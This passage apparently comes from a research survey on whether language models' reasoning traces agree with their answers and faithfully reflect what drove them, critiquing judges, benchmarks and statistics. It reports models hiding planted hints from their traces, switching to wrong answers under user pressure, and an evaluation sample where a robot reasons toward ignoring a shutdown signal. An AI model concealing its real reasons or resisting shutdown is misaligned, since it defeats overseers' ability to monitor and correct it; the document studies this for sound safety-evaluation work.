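| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9 | 0.7–1.9 | 9.0–20.6 |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1 | 0.9–2.1 | 13.3–21.8 |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0 | 1.0–2.7 | 11.6–27.0 |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3 | 6.3–8.9 | 18.0–28.1 |

The paper concludes that models contradict their own reasoning at least twice as often in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that in those languages they often reach right answers for the wrong reasons. The detailed results support these conclusions much less than the overall rates do.

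The judge flagged right answers more often in Korean than in the other languages, mostly because of world history questions. On those questions in Korean, it flagged between 44 and 51 percent of each model's right answers. It flagged at most about 2 percent in the same subject in other languages, and less than 4 percent in most other Korean subjects. Models don't usually all reason badly in just one subject and one language while still answering correctly. A fault in the test materials seems more likely; perhaps the judge saw the options in a different order from the models. If world history makes up about an eighth of the questions, it adds around six points to the Korean rate for right answers, and without it the rate would be roughly 1 to 4 percent, close to the other languages.

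Hindi's high overall rate instead comes from wrong answers, which the judge flagged far more often than right ones in every language. Qwen2.5-32B got 30 percent of questions wrong in Hindi, against 13 percent in English. Its overall rate was 7.8 percent in Hindi and 2.96 percent in English, but among right answers the rates were almost the same, at 1.63 percent in Hindi and 1.5 percent in English.

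Why it did so is unclear. A model that doesn't know the answer may argue vaguely and then guess, which would be a real inconsistency. But Llama 4 Scout could answer 87 percent of the English questions itself, and if it sometimes relied on its own knowledge, as Opus did with the students' work, it would disagree with wrong answers even when the trace clearly supported them.

The leak has the opposite effect. The judge's prompt includes a worked example in which the trace gives B as the answer on the grounds that Mars is the biggest planet, and the expected verdict is B. A judge that follows this example will accept a stated conclusion even when the reasoning doesn't lead to it.

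### How far the judge can be trusted

To test the judge, Ovalle and colleagues collected 72 human annotations, with two annotators for each group of traces. The annotators chose the same option 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. The researchers then dropped the cases where the annotators disagreed and compared the judge with the annotators on the remaining 24. The judge agreed with them on 15 (62.5 percent), with a kappa of 0.53. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for this agreement is wide, from about 43 to 79 percent.

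The judge misread nine of 24 traces, which seems too many for it to measure a rate of 3 percent, but it can't have done so badly on the full set. Whenever it misreads a consistent trace, it picks a different option from the model and so reports an inconsistency. If it had misread more than a third of the English traces, it would have flagged about a third of them. It flagged at most 3.1 percent, so the 24 cases must have been much harder than average.

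The low English rates therefore limit the judge's false alarms in English to about 3 percent. But if real inconsistencies are rare, false alarms could still outnumber them, as with the judges that looked for unsound solutions. A difference between rates of 1 and 3 percent could come from the models or from the judge.

The paper's appendix seems to contain a false alarm. In a trace about population growth, the model considers four options, rejects A because Africa doesn't have the lowest economic growth, and chooses D. The judge returned A, with an explanation that fits D just as well.

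Measuring rates this low would take many more human labels. If the judge flags none of 300 traces that human readers agree are consistent, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 percent. The researchers would need to repeat this for each language they compare, and would need a separate sample of inconsistent traces to find out how many the judge misses.

Translation adds errors that English outputs can't have. A native speaker checked 30 translated Spanish traces and found errors in two, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 21 percent. Ovalle and colleagues report no such check for Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian or Korean. Most translation errors probably don't change which option a trace supports, but even a few that do would matter when the rates are this low. A translator could also turn a muddled trace into clearer English and hide an inconsistency. Translating English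 traces into Korean and back, then running the judge on them again, would show how much translation alone changes the rate.

Despite these reservations, the study suggests that open contradictions are uncommon when these models answer factual questions correctly. It doesn't establish how uncommon they are, or that language makes much difference.

### When users push back

The stated answer differs from the one the reasoning implies much more often when a user keeps objecting. Li and colleagues asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times, in random order and without new evidence. Some challenges expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or to what most people think, and two suggested a wrong answer.

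In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found and first gave the right answer, C. When asked "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its reasoning trace, which ended with "The answer is C", but its reply to the user was D.

The researchers took every question that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong. They had a judge read the trace for the first wrong answer and report which answer the reasoning led to. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a separate reasoning trace. MT-Consistency is a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, each with four options.

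| Test | Reasoning | Switched to a wrong answer | Trace still right at the first wrong answer | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 12.0% | 50.7% | 39–62 |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 9–19 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 50.0% | 35–65 |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 9–24 |
| MT-Consistency, options removed | on | 25.4% | 55.1% | 43–66 |
| GSM8K | on | 4.3% | 32.0% | 17–52 |

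On the multiple-choice tests, when a model first switched to a wrong answer, its trace still reached the right one about half the time with reasoning on and 13 to 15 percent of the time with it off. Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer.

This effect is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the model also switched much less often with reasoning on. Out of every 100 MT-Consistency questions that it first answered correctly, it switched on about 12 with reasoning and 30 without. The trace was still right in about 6 of those 12 switches and 4 of those 30. Reasoning mainly reduced switches without a right trace, from about 26 to 6 per 100, while switches with a right trace rose only from about 4 to 6.

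The leak does less harm here than in the language study because this judge looks for the answer given in the trace. If that answer is C and the reply gives D, the output is inconsistent however the model reached C. The inconsistency doesn't show that the reasoning behind C was sound. The judge also read at most 6,000 characters of each trace, so it could have missed a late change of answer if truncation removed the end.

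To check the judge, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompt and 260 of the same traces, including 100 with a right trace and a wrong answer. Of those 100, GPT-4o named the same letter as the judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and named a different letter in one. When the trace and the answer were both right, it found a clear conclusion every time, so the traces that disagree with their answers are more ambiguous as a group. Leaving out the unconfirmed cases would lower the figure of about 50 percent to roughly 43, which is still three times the rate with reasoning off. However, two models given the same prompt can agree and both be wrong.

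On GSM8K the share was only 32 percent. Li and colleagues argue that this is expected in arithmetic, where the answer is just the last step of the working and has little room to differ from it. The explanation makes sense, but the figure is eight cases out of 25 and its interval includes 50 percent, so these data can't show that arithmetic is an exception.

Results from other models also rest on few cases. The trace of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has a separate reasoning channel, still contained the right answer in 12 of 14 first wrong switches on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 4 31B was set up to write its reasoning in the same message as its answer, and that reasoning still contained the right answer in about a fifth of cases on both tests, though on MMLU-Pro that was two cases out of nine. An earlier version of the experiment, with a fixed order of challenges and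 a different judge, gave 69 percent for Qwen3-32B with reasoning and 23 percent without. The share was higher with reasoning at all five model sizes tested, but its exact value clearly depends on the set-up.

Although the trace often keeps the right answer, rewriting the final answer to agree with it made the models less accurate. Li and colleagues tried this whenever the judge found a mismatch. On MT-Consistency, the rewriting corrected 13 percent of the answers it was applied to and turned 56 percent from right to wrong, lowering final accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 percent and spoiled 35 percent, lowering accuracy by 1.7 points. They explain that a trace written under pressure also discusses the user's wrong suggestion, and the rewritten answer often matches that suggestion instead.

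There may also be a simpler reason. Rewriting can spoil an answer only if it was right to begin with, so on MT-Consistency the final answer was right in at least 56 percent of all the mismatches. The headline figure covers only the moments when an answer first went wrong, when the trace was often more reliable.

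## Asking a judge whether the trace and the answer agree

Researchers can also show a judge the whole output, with the answer unmasked, and ask whether the trace and the answer agree. xFinder, the trained extractor described earlier, can return "[No valid answer]", so it might already do part of this job, and Molfese and colleagues tested whether it does.

When xFinder and the human annotators disagreed, xFinder had mostly returned a letter where the annotators had found no valid answer. In one such case, a small model was asked which capital city lies outside its country's central core. It wrote that Cairo lies inside the core, then answered "D. Cairo".

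The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to create many more conflicting outputs from the MMLU-Redux questions. In some, Gemini kept a model's original reasoning but replaced the final answer with one that the reasoning contradicts. In others, it argued for several options to the same question. Under the human annotators' rules, neither kind of output has a valid answer. xFinder recognised this in 1.3 percent of the outputs with a replaced answer and 3.3 percent of those that argued for several options.

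An extractor that always returns a letter can only raise a score compared with the human rules, because it turns some zeros into ones and never the reverse. Suppose two models each give a valid, correct answer to 600 of 1,000 questions, but one contradicts itself in 20 outputs and the other in 200. If a quarter of the letters extracted from those outputs happen to be right, the first model scores 60.5 percent and the less coherent one scores 65 percent. The effect is probably smaller in real outputs, since the 11 contradictions that the annotators found in 250 reasoned outputs would add about one point at the same rate.

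It is also harsh to judge an extractor by the 1.3 percent, because an output with a swapped last line still states a final answer. The 3.3 percent is harder to excuse, because an output with arguments for several options may not contain a final choice.

### Six kinds of inconsistency

Reliably finding such conflicts requires a judge instructed to look for them. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) presents one for AI safety evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception or resisting shutdown. Evaluators often use the traces from these tests as evidence of how a model weighed its options, but a trace is weak evidence of this if it has no connection with the answer. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the judge checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

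The judge receives the question, the trace and the answer. If there is no answer, it returns "not applicable". Otherwise it picks the first description in the list below that fits. The examples are invented and use the figurine question, where A is Europe and B is Africa.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The trace doesn't engage with the question | "The user is asking about figurines." Answer: A |
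| Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues for incompatible conclusions | "Most sites are in Europe. Most sites are in Africa." Answer: A |
| Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent and leads nowhere | "Asia is large, and ivory is old, so continents matter." Answer: A |
| Reasoning reversal | The trace reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another | "So it must be Europe." Answer: B |
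| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores a specific point that the trace raised | "It is Europe, but I should mention the finds in Siberia." Answer: A |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to have produced the answer | "I need to compare the continents." Answer: A |

If nothing on the list fits, the output counts as consistent. Santano fixed the order because judges otherwise tend to choose familiar labels, such as reversal, even when a less common one fits better.

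Only a reversal is a clear conflict between the trace and the answer. Absent or perfunctory reasoning doesn't support any particular answer, and contradictory reasoning is a fault within the trace, whatever the answer. An overall inconsistency rate counts all six kinds together, so two models with the same rate may have quite different problems.

### A test on 60 transcripts

To test the judge, Santano took outputs that DeepSeek V4 Pro had written for a safety evaluation about power-seeking and self-preservation. The set contains 15 unedited consistent outputs, five borderline cases, eight outputs to which consistency doesn't apply, and 32 that Santano made inconsistent by editing either the trace or the answer. In one of these 32, a warehouse robot reasons at length that it should ignore a shutdown signal, and the edited answer begins "I must shut down now."

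Three models tried the task with the same instructions.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The choice of judge could therefore greatly change a published inconsistency rate. If 10 percent of outputs were inconsistent, a judge with a recall of 0.39 would flag 3.9 percent of outputs and one with a recall of 0.71 would flag 7.1 percent, not counting false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash also often failed to return its verdict in the required form. Santano chose Opus after repeatedly revising the instructions and comparing the judges on this benchmark, so Opus's results there may somewhat overstate how well it performs.

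Opus was best at recognising perfunctory reasoning (recall 0.83), absent reasoning (0.80) and reversals (0.75). It did worse on abandonment (0.62) and confusion (0.50), and it identified none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning. Santano suggests that contradiction and incoherence are matters of degree, or that the edits were too subtle. Each recall figure comes from fewer than ten outputs.

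The overall recall of 0.71 is hard to reconcile with the results for individual labels. If Opus had missed 29 percent of the 32 edited outputs, it would have labelled about nine of them "consistent" or "not applicable", but the published precision for those two labels allows only about two such mistakes. The recall figure may therefore count some outputs as missed because Opus flagged them with the wrong label. If so, Opus detects faults more reliably than it identifies their type.

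Edited outputs are also a limited guide to natural ones. An editor knows exactly what fault they planted, while a natural trace may digress, contain partial corrections and end ambiguously. All 60 outputs came from one model and one evaluation with open-ended questions, although Santano later used the judge on other models and on multiple-choice tests. Opus raised no false alarms on the 15 consistent outputs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 18 percent.

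### Rates from 0 to 26 percent

Santano then ran Opus on outputs from three models. The table shows the percentage it flagged in two of the tests. MORU has open-ended questions about moral dilemmas. SAD, the Situational Awareness Dataset, has multiple-choice questions about the model itself, such as which stage of its development a given text would come from.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
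|---|---|---|---|
| MORU | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| SAD, stages of development | 15.0 | 26.0 | 7.0 |

Across all the tests, the rates ranged from 0 to 26 percent, but the zeros come from a test with only one output per model. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions. Santano suggests this is because a model that only has to give a letter may treat the reasoning as a formality. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in subject, and gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern. Asking the same questions with and without options would separate the effect of format from that of subject.

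Most of the flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence of how often answers contradict traces. One DeepSeek output that Opus flagged with high confidence had no trace, only the answer "(B) No". Gemini's 26 percent is particularly doubtful, because most of its flags were for thin reasoning and Google returned only a summary of each trace, which may have left out much of the reasoning.

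Studies that count a narrower fault find lower rates. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested models that read images, with extended reasoning on and off. On average, 2.74 percent of their responses contained a logical contradiction.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on questions and a program rewards some of its outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing encourages the model to keep its trace in line with that answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured what happens to consistency. (They are not the group that tested rule-based matchers.) They define a *consistency rate* over N outputs:

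consistency rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[judge labels trace i and answer i "consistent"]

GPT-4o-mini judged versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and video. The next table gives consistency rates in percent on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos. People also checked 50 outputs from each test.

| Training | MathVista, judge | MathVista, people | MMVU, judge | MMVU, people |
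|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 85.2 | 88 | 82.3 | 86 |
| The same, then rewards for right answers | 81.3 | 82 | 79.7 | 82 |
| The same, then rewards for right and consistent answers | 87.5 | 90 | 82.8 | 86 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered consistency in all four comparisons. The human figures add little evidence for this, because the drops from 88 to 82 percent and from 86 to 82 percent amount to three and two outputs. They also don't show that the judge was accurate, since people and the judge could report similar rates while flagging different outputs.

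Other studies of models that read images or video also found more disagreement after reinforcement learning. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOP2R*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract an answer from each trace and compared it with the final answer. The two disagreed in less than 5 percent of outputs after training on worked examples, but in 16 percent or more for two models that then went through reinforcement learning with a single reward. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, report that rewards for right answers made inconsistency worse, but they also count incomplete derivations and weak evidence as inconsistency. *CORA* (2026) also describes traces that contradict their answers after this kind of training.

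The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Huang and colleagues started with a model that Video-R1's developers had already trained on worked examples, and the judge in their study labeled 15 to 18 percent of its outputs inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues found less than 5 percent for what appears to be the same model. The two studies used different questions, judges and procedures, so a rate from one can't serve as a baseline for the other.

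The 18.4 percent of outputs in which Huang and colleagues report that correct reasoning led to a wrong answer also looks too large. That figure is for the final Video-R1 model on MMVU, and they report that flawed reasoning led to a right answer in another 2.5 percent. The model's accuracy on MMVU was 62.9 percent. If it had given the answers its traces supported, its accuracy would have been about 79 percent, although no model in the study scored above 66. The researchers probably counted some traces as correct that didn't lead to the right answer.

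In a second test, which needs no judge, they gave each model its own trace again with the options in a different order and checked whether it still chose the same option. On MMVU, the model trained on worked examples did so 31.4 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers, the figure was 49.8 percent, so consistency *improved* by this measure. The researchers explain that traces often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and the model repeats C even when C now stands for something else. The test counts this as inconsistent, although the model is giving the letter its trace states. The test would be more informative if the researchers removed the option letters from the traces first.

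### When most of the flags are wrong

Opus's precision of 0.96 on the edited outputs doesn't mean that 96 percent of its flags would be right in ordinary use. Precision depends on how common inconsistency is. If a share π of outputs is inconsistent, and the judge has recall r and flags a share f of the consistent outputs by mistake, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are inconsistent, and the judge has a recall of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. The false-alarm rate is an assumption, although Claude Fable 5 had about the same rate on the clean physics solutions described earlier. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are inconsistent, and the judge flags about 14 of them. It also flags about 39 of the 980 consistent ones. Only 14 of its 53 flags, or about 27 percent, are right.

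On Santano's benchmark, which has 32 inconsistent outputs and 15 consistent ones, the same judge would make about 23 correct flags and less than one false one, for a precision of 97 percent. Its precision is higher here only because the mix of outputs is different.

The table shows the precision, in percent, of a judge with a recall of 0.71.

| Outputs that are inconsistent | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 4% | False-alarm rate 10% |
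|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | 27 | 13 |
| 10% | 89 | 66 | 44 |
| 26% | 96 | 86 | 71 |

When inconsistency is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves the accuracy of a judge's flags far more than raising recall does. If the judge in the example caught all 20 inconsistent outputs but still raised 39 false alarms, only 34 percent of its flags would be correct.

The 4 percent in the example would be too high for the MORU outputs from DeepSeek and Gemini, because Opus flagged only about 1 percent of them. It could be about right, or too low, for the tests on which Opus flagged 15 or 26 percent.

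Low precision matters most when researchers report the share of flagged outputs as the share of inconsistent ones. In the example, they would report 5.3 percent when the true share is 2 percent. The flags are still useful if people read the flagged outputs, because those 53 contain 14 of the 20 real cases. The six missed cases are much harder to find, since a reader would have to go through about 160 of the 947 unflagged outputs to find one.

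### What readers find hard

Such a correction relies on people being able to recognise inconsistent outputs. How well they do this depends on exactly what they are asked. The table shows how often people agreed with each other in four studies.

| Study | What readers decided | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows* | whether a trace mostly tries to solve a problem or concludes that it is unsolvable | kappa 0.96 |
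| Jiang and colleagues | which answer a trace supports | 95% |
| *RFEval* | which answer a part of the output supports | kappa 0.92 |
| *Can LLMs Reason* | whether a step of legal reasoning is present | 97%, kappa 0.14 |

The highest kappa is for the broadest question. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 traces, and a judge agreed with each of them almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.94). In Jiang and colleagues' study, people extracted answers from 400 traces, and the judge was right on 96.5 percent of them. Most disagreements involved unclear reasoning or guesses. An error rate of 3.5 percent could account for most of a mismatch rate below 5 percent, but not for a mismatch rate of 16 percent.

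The last row of the table comes from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), in which three people marked whether models had carried out the expected steps in human rights cases. Kappa is so low because nearly every step was present, and it can also be low when inconsistencies are rare. If two people each flag two of 100 traces but never the same one, they agree on 96 percent of the traces, yet their kappa is −0.02. A study of rare faults should therefore report how many flags its readers shared.

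Identifying a trace's conclusion is harder than identifying an answer. A trace may go through Africa, then Asia, then Europe, with only the last as its conclusion. Santano instructed the judge to treat such exploration as normal, but one of the published flags shows that exploration can still be hard to tell from a conclusion. On a MORU question about drilling that might kill unknown organisms, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it should not make a recommendation. It noted that it could offer a general statement about ethics, then settled on "a brief refusal" and gave one. Opus flagged this as abandonment because the answer left out the general statement, but a reader could just as well conclude that the model considered the statement and decided against it.

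A simpler program can be even worse at telling exploration from contradiction. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) used a small classifier to check each pair of neighbouring sentences for conflict. Depending on the model, it marked an average of 14 to 24 percent of the pairs as contradictory. Many of these are probably false alarms, since "It could be Africa" followed by "Most sites are in Europe" is ordinary deliberation. The classifier also can't detect a conflict between sentences that are pages apart, and a one-sentence answer automatically gets a perfect score. The paper cites earlier work in which checks of this type had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

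To allow for self-correction, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) counts two successive parts of an output as continuous if they support the same answer, or if the later part identifies a specific flaw in the earlier one and explains the change. Suppose a trace wrongly concludes that most figurines come from Africa, and the correct option is A. The answer "Africa has the oldest human fossils, but the question is about figurines, so A" passes, whereas a bare "Answer: A" fails because it doesn't explain the change.

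The rule is sensible, but people find it harder to apply than identifying an answer. Kappa was about 0.70 for whether an output had explained its change of answer, compared with 0.92 for which answer a part of the output supported. The judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the human verdict on 93.8 percent of the explanations. This high match rate is compatible with a kappa of 0.70 if most outputs contain no such change.

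Readers also disagree about how complete the reasoning has to be. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on whether traces were sound. The two disagreed mostly over borderline cases, such as a trace with a partly correct set-up and a missing step, or one that reached the right answer by an unsupported shortcut. A stricter definition of soundness can make the labels more uniform, but it also changes what the rate measures. Under the study's strict rule, a trace fails if it contains a mistake in any necessary step, even one that leaves the answer unchanged.

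Long traces make this harder. In Han and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 13,403 tokens per programming problem, compared with 372 when it judged whether a scientific paper was acceptable. A careful reader might need more than half an hour for one of the longer outputs, and could easily forget an early claim that a later one contradicts. Molfese and colleagues measured near-perfect human agreement on outputs of at most 512 tokens. Agreement could be much lower on traces 20 times as long, so researchers would need to measure it before using people to check a judge.

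## What a consistent trace does not show

Even if a judge never made a mistake about consistency, we still wouldn't know how the model reached its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answered A (Mississippian). When they added a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B (Hohokam), the model switched to B.

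In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam built the mounds and grew maize and squash, and it never mentioned the professor. The second response would pass the checks in the last two sections because its reasoning and answer both support B, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out what changed the answer. The first response is more faithful, yet a judge could call it inconsistent because most of its argument favours A.

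Anyone with the transcript can check consistency by comparing the reasoning with the answer. Faithfulness depends on what the model would have answered without the professor's opinion. Because a transcript records only one run, testing faithfulness requires changing the prompt or the trace and running the model again. For this reason, Santano calls consistency necessary but not sufficient for monitoring a model through its traces.

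Many researchers treat traces as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### The first experiments

Three experiments are standard.

| Experiment | What the researchers change | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a hint | the prompt | the answer follows the hint, but the trace doesn't mention it |
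| Cutting the trace short | the end of the trace | the answer stays the same |
| Corrupting a step | one sentence of the trace | the answer stays the same |

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to steer models towards a particular option. The models chose that option, but their traces gave other reasons. Some later reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

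The other two experiments test whether the trace affects the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran them on a 175-billion-parameter model using eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each point. The full trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three tests of school science, but it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a test of algebra problems.

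The researchers corrupted traces by having a language model insert a mistake and letting the reasoning continue from there. One problem says that 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 percent. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model being tested calculated 6 percent, saw that this was not an option and chose 4.67 percent. Its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

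The model seemed to rely on its trace mainly for tasks it did poorly on without one. Without a trace, it correctly answered 96 percent of the easiest science questions but 28 percent of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the larger model's.

These results are dated, since the traces averaged four sentences and the models had no special training in long reasoning. The experiments also have a limit that still applies. If the answer stays the same after part of the trace is removed, the model didn't need the missing text, but that text may still describe how the model reached the answer. A person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can also write out a correct derivation. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and compare it with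 the trace.

### Hints and reasoning models

Chua and Evans repeated the hint experiment in January 2025 with three models trained to reason at length. They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer because of a hint. A judge then decided whether the trace described the hint's influence, and merely repeating the hint didn't count. The table shows the percentage of traces that described this influence.

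| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the suggested option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for the option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models described the hint much more often than the other models did, but in most rows they still left it out more than half the time. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged its influence occasionally at most.

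Some traces that omit the hint may still be faithful. Models changed their answers about 1 to 5 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the hints, and they switched on roughly 10 to 30 percent of questions when given hints. A few of the switches made with a hint were therefore probably unrelated to it, and a faithful trace would not mention the hint in those cases.

The results also depend heavily on the grader, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and graded the same traces in two ways. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7 percent of them faithful, while a combination of text patterns and a smaller model rated 82.6 percent faithful. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The judge rated 74.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1's traces faithful,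 whereas Anthropic researchers reported 39 percent for the same model in 2025, using different questions and hints.

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can also overstate how well it detects mentions of a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, report that their judge agreed with their own labels on 80 percent of traces, but detected mentions of the hint with only 36 percent precision and 31 percent recall. Those figures imply that about 16 percent of the traces mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the labels about 84 percent of the time.

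Newer models often ignore planted hints, which leaves fewer switched answers to study, so some researchers use no hint at all. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reversed ordinary comparison questions and found models giving contradictory answers, each with an argument that would look coherent on its own.

### When has the model settled on an answer?

Cutting the trace gives only indirect evidence of when a model makes up its mind. In May 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to follow the process from inside, using nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. (They are not the group that had users push back against right answers.)

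They split each trace into steps and read the model's internal state after each one with a *logit lens*. This method applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate calculations, which gives a probability for every possible next token. If the reference answer's token had a probability above 0.3, they treated the model as having settled on the answer. A separate program searched the text written so far for the reference answer. Over T steps,

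alignment = (1/T) × Σ 1[(pₜ > 0.3) agrees with wₜ]

where pₜ is the estimated probability after step t, and wₜ records whether the answer has appeared in the text by then. The average was 61.9 percent.

The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The largest type included 58.0 percent of the mismatches, and they conclude that in these the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing text that looked like deliberation. In one planning problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's estimated probability passed 0.8 at the first step, and the trace continued for more than 30 further steps.

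That example fits the conclusion, but the rule behind the 58.0 percent counts any step where the estimate and the text disagree and the estimate has moved by less than 0.02. The estimate doesn't have to be high, so the rule also covers the reverse case, in which the text already contains the answer and the estimate stays near zero.

The reverse case may be common. Li and colleagues found that about 85.4 percent of these mismatches came from outputs in which the estimate was less than two steps ahead of the text, if at all. In these outputs, the model could normally have settled on an answer at most one step before the text did, unless the program failed to recognise the answer when the model wrote it. So the share of mismatches that really followed an early decision could be far below 58.0 percent.

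The estimate can lag, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. A model had to find the minimum of an expression. When it had proved that the minimum was at least 16, the estimated probability of the answer was still 0.00. The estimate jumped to 1.00 at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The researchers acknowledge that the lens may detect that a model is about to state an answer rather than that it knows the answer.

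The estimate has other weaknesses:

- It follows the reference answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer can count as aligned at every step.
- On MMLU-Pro, four models had alignment of about 90 percent and the other five had between 13 and 25 percent. Such a clean split suggests that the lens or the text search worked differently for different models.
- Another method of reading internal states, Patchscopes, agreed with the lens on only about 75 percent of steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not.

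Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly changed the average, and a trained version of the lens gave almost identical readings in four tests. But these checks can't reveal an error that all versions of the lens share.

Li and colleagues got better evidence by cutting traces short. In 2,088 outputs, they stopped the trace at a flagged step and asked the model for its answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. The difference was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles, but there was no difference on MATH-500 or the hard science questions of GPQA. They chose the flagged step with the highest estimate in each output, so the result is weak evidence about a typical flagged step.

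The same group also replaced the text of such steps with text from other outputs. This barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it by about two points. Together, the two experiments support the claim that some traces continue after the model no longer needs them, mostly on simpler tasks, but they don't establish that this accounts for 58.0 percent of mismatches.

### When the trace is missing or summarised

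Li and colleagues could inspect every step because they ran open models on their own computers. Evaluators who use a commercial model through its provider may not even receive the trace.

Santano encountered several versions of this problem in the July 2026 study of safety evaluations. GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning text because OpenAI's default setting for reasoning effort was "none", whereas the other models' default was "high". A different interface would have provided a summary of the reasoning, but rerunning the tests would have cost too much, so Santano dropped the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned full traces, but some were gibberish. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only summaries.

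A summary of a reasoning trace can mislead a judge. In one example, Gemini had to identify which stage of the model's development a piece of software configuration came from. In the summary, Gemini first leaned towards pretraining, then ended by saying that the question's wording pointed to an evaluation. Gemini answered "pretraining", and the judge flagged a reversal. That is a fair reading of the summary, but the full trace may have returned to pretraining before the answer. A summary could also hide a real contradiction by omitting the step that caused it.

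Researchers who have only a summary of a trace also can't run experiments that cut or corrupt the trace itself. They can still add a hint to the prompt, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or whatever wrote the summary could have left it out.

The visible answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5 percent of its traces but only 72.5 percent of the answers that followed, and this gap was one of the two smallest among the models tested. The search counted any mention of the hint, including those with no acknowledgment that it influenced the answer, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

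### What an incomplete trace is still good for

Some researchers think the hint experiments make traces look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace compresses a very large computation, so it has to leave things out. An omission makes the trace incomplete, but it doesn't mean the reasoning it contains is false.

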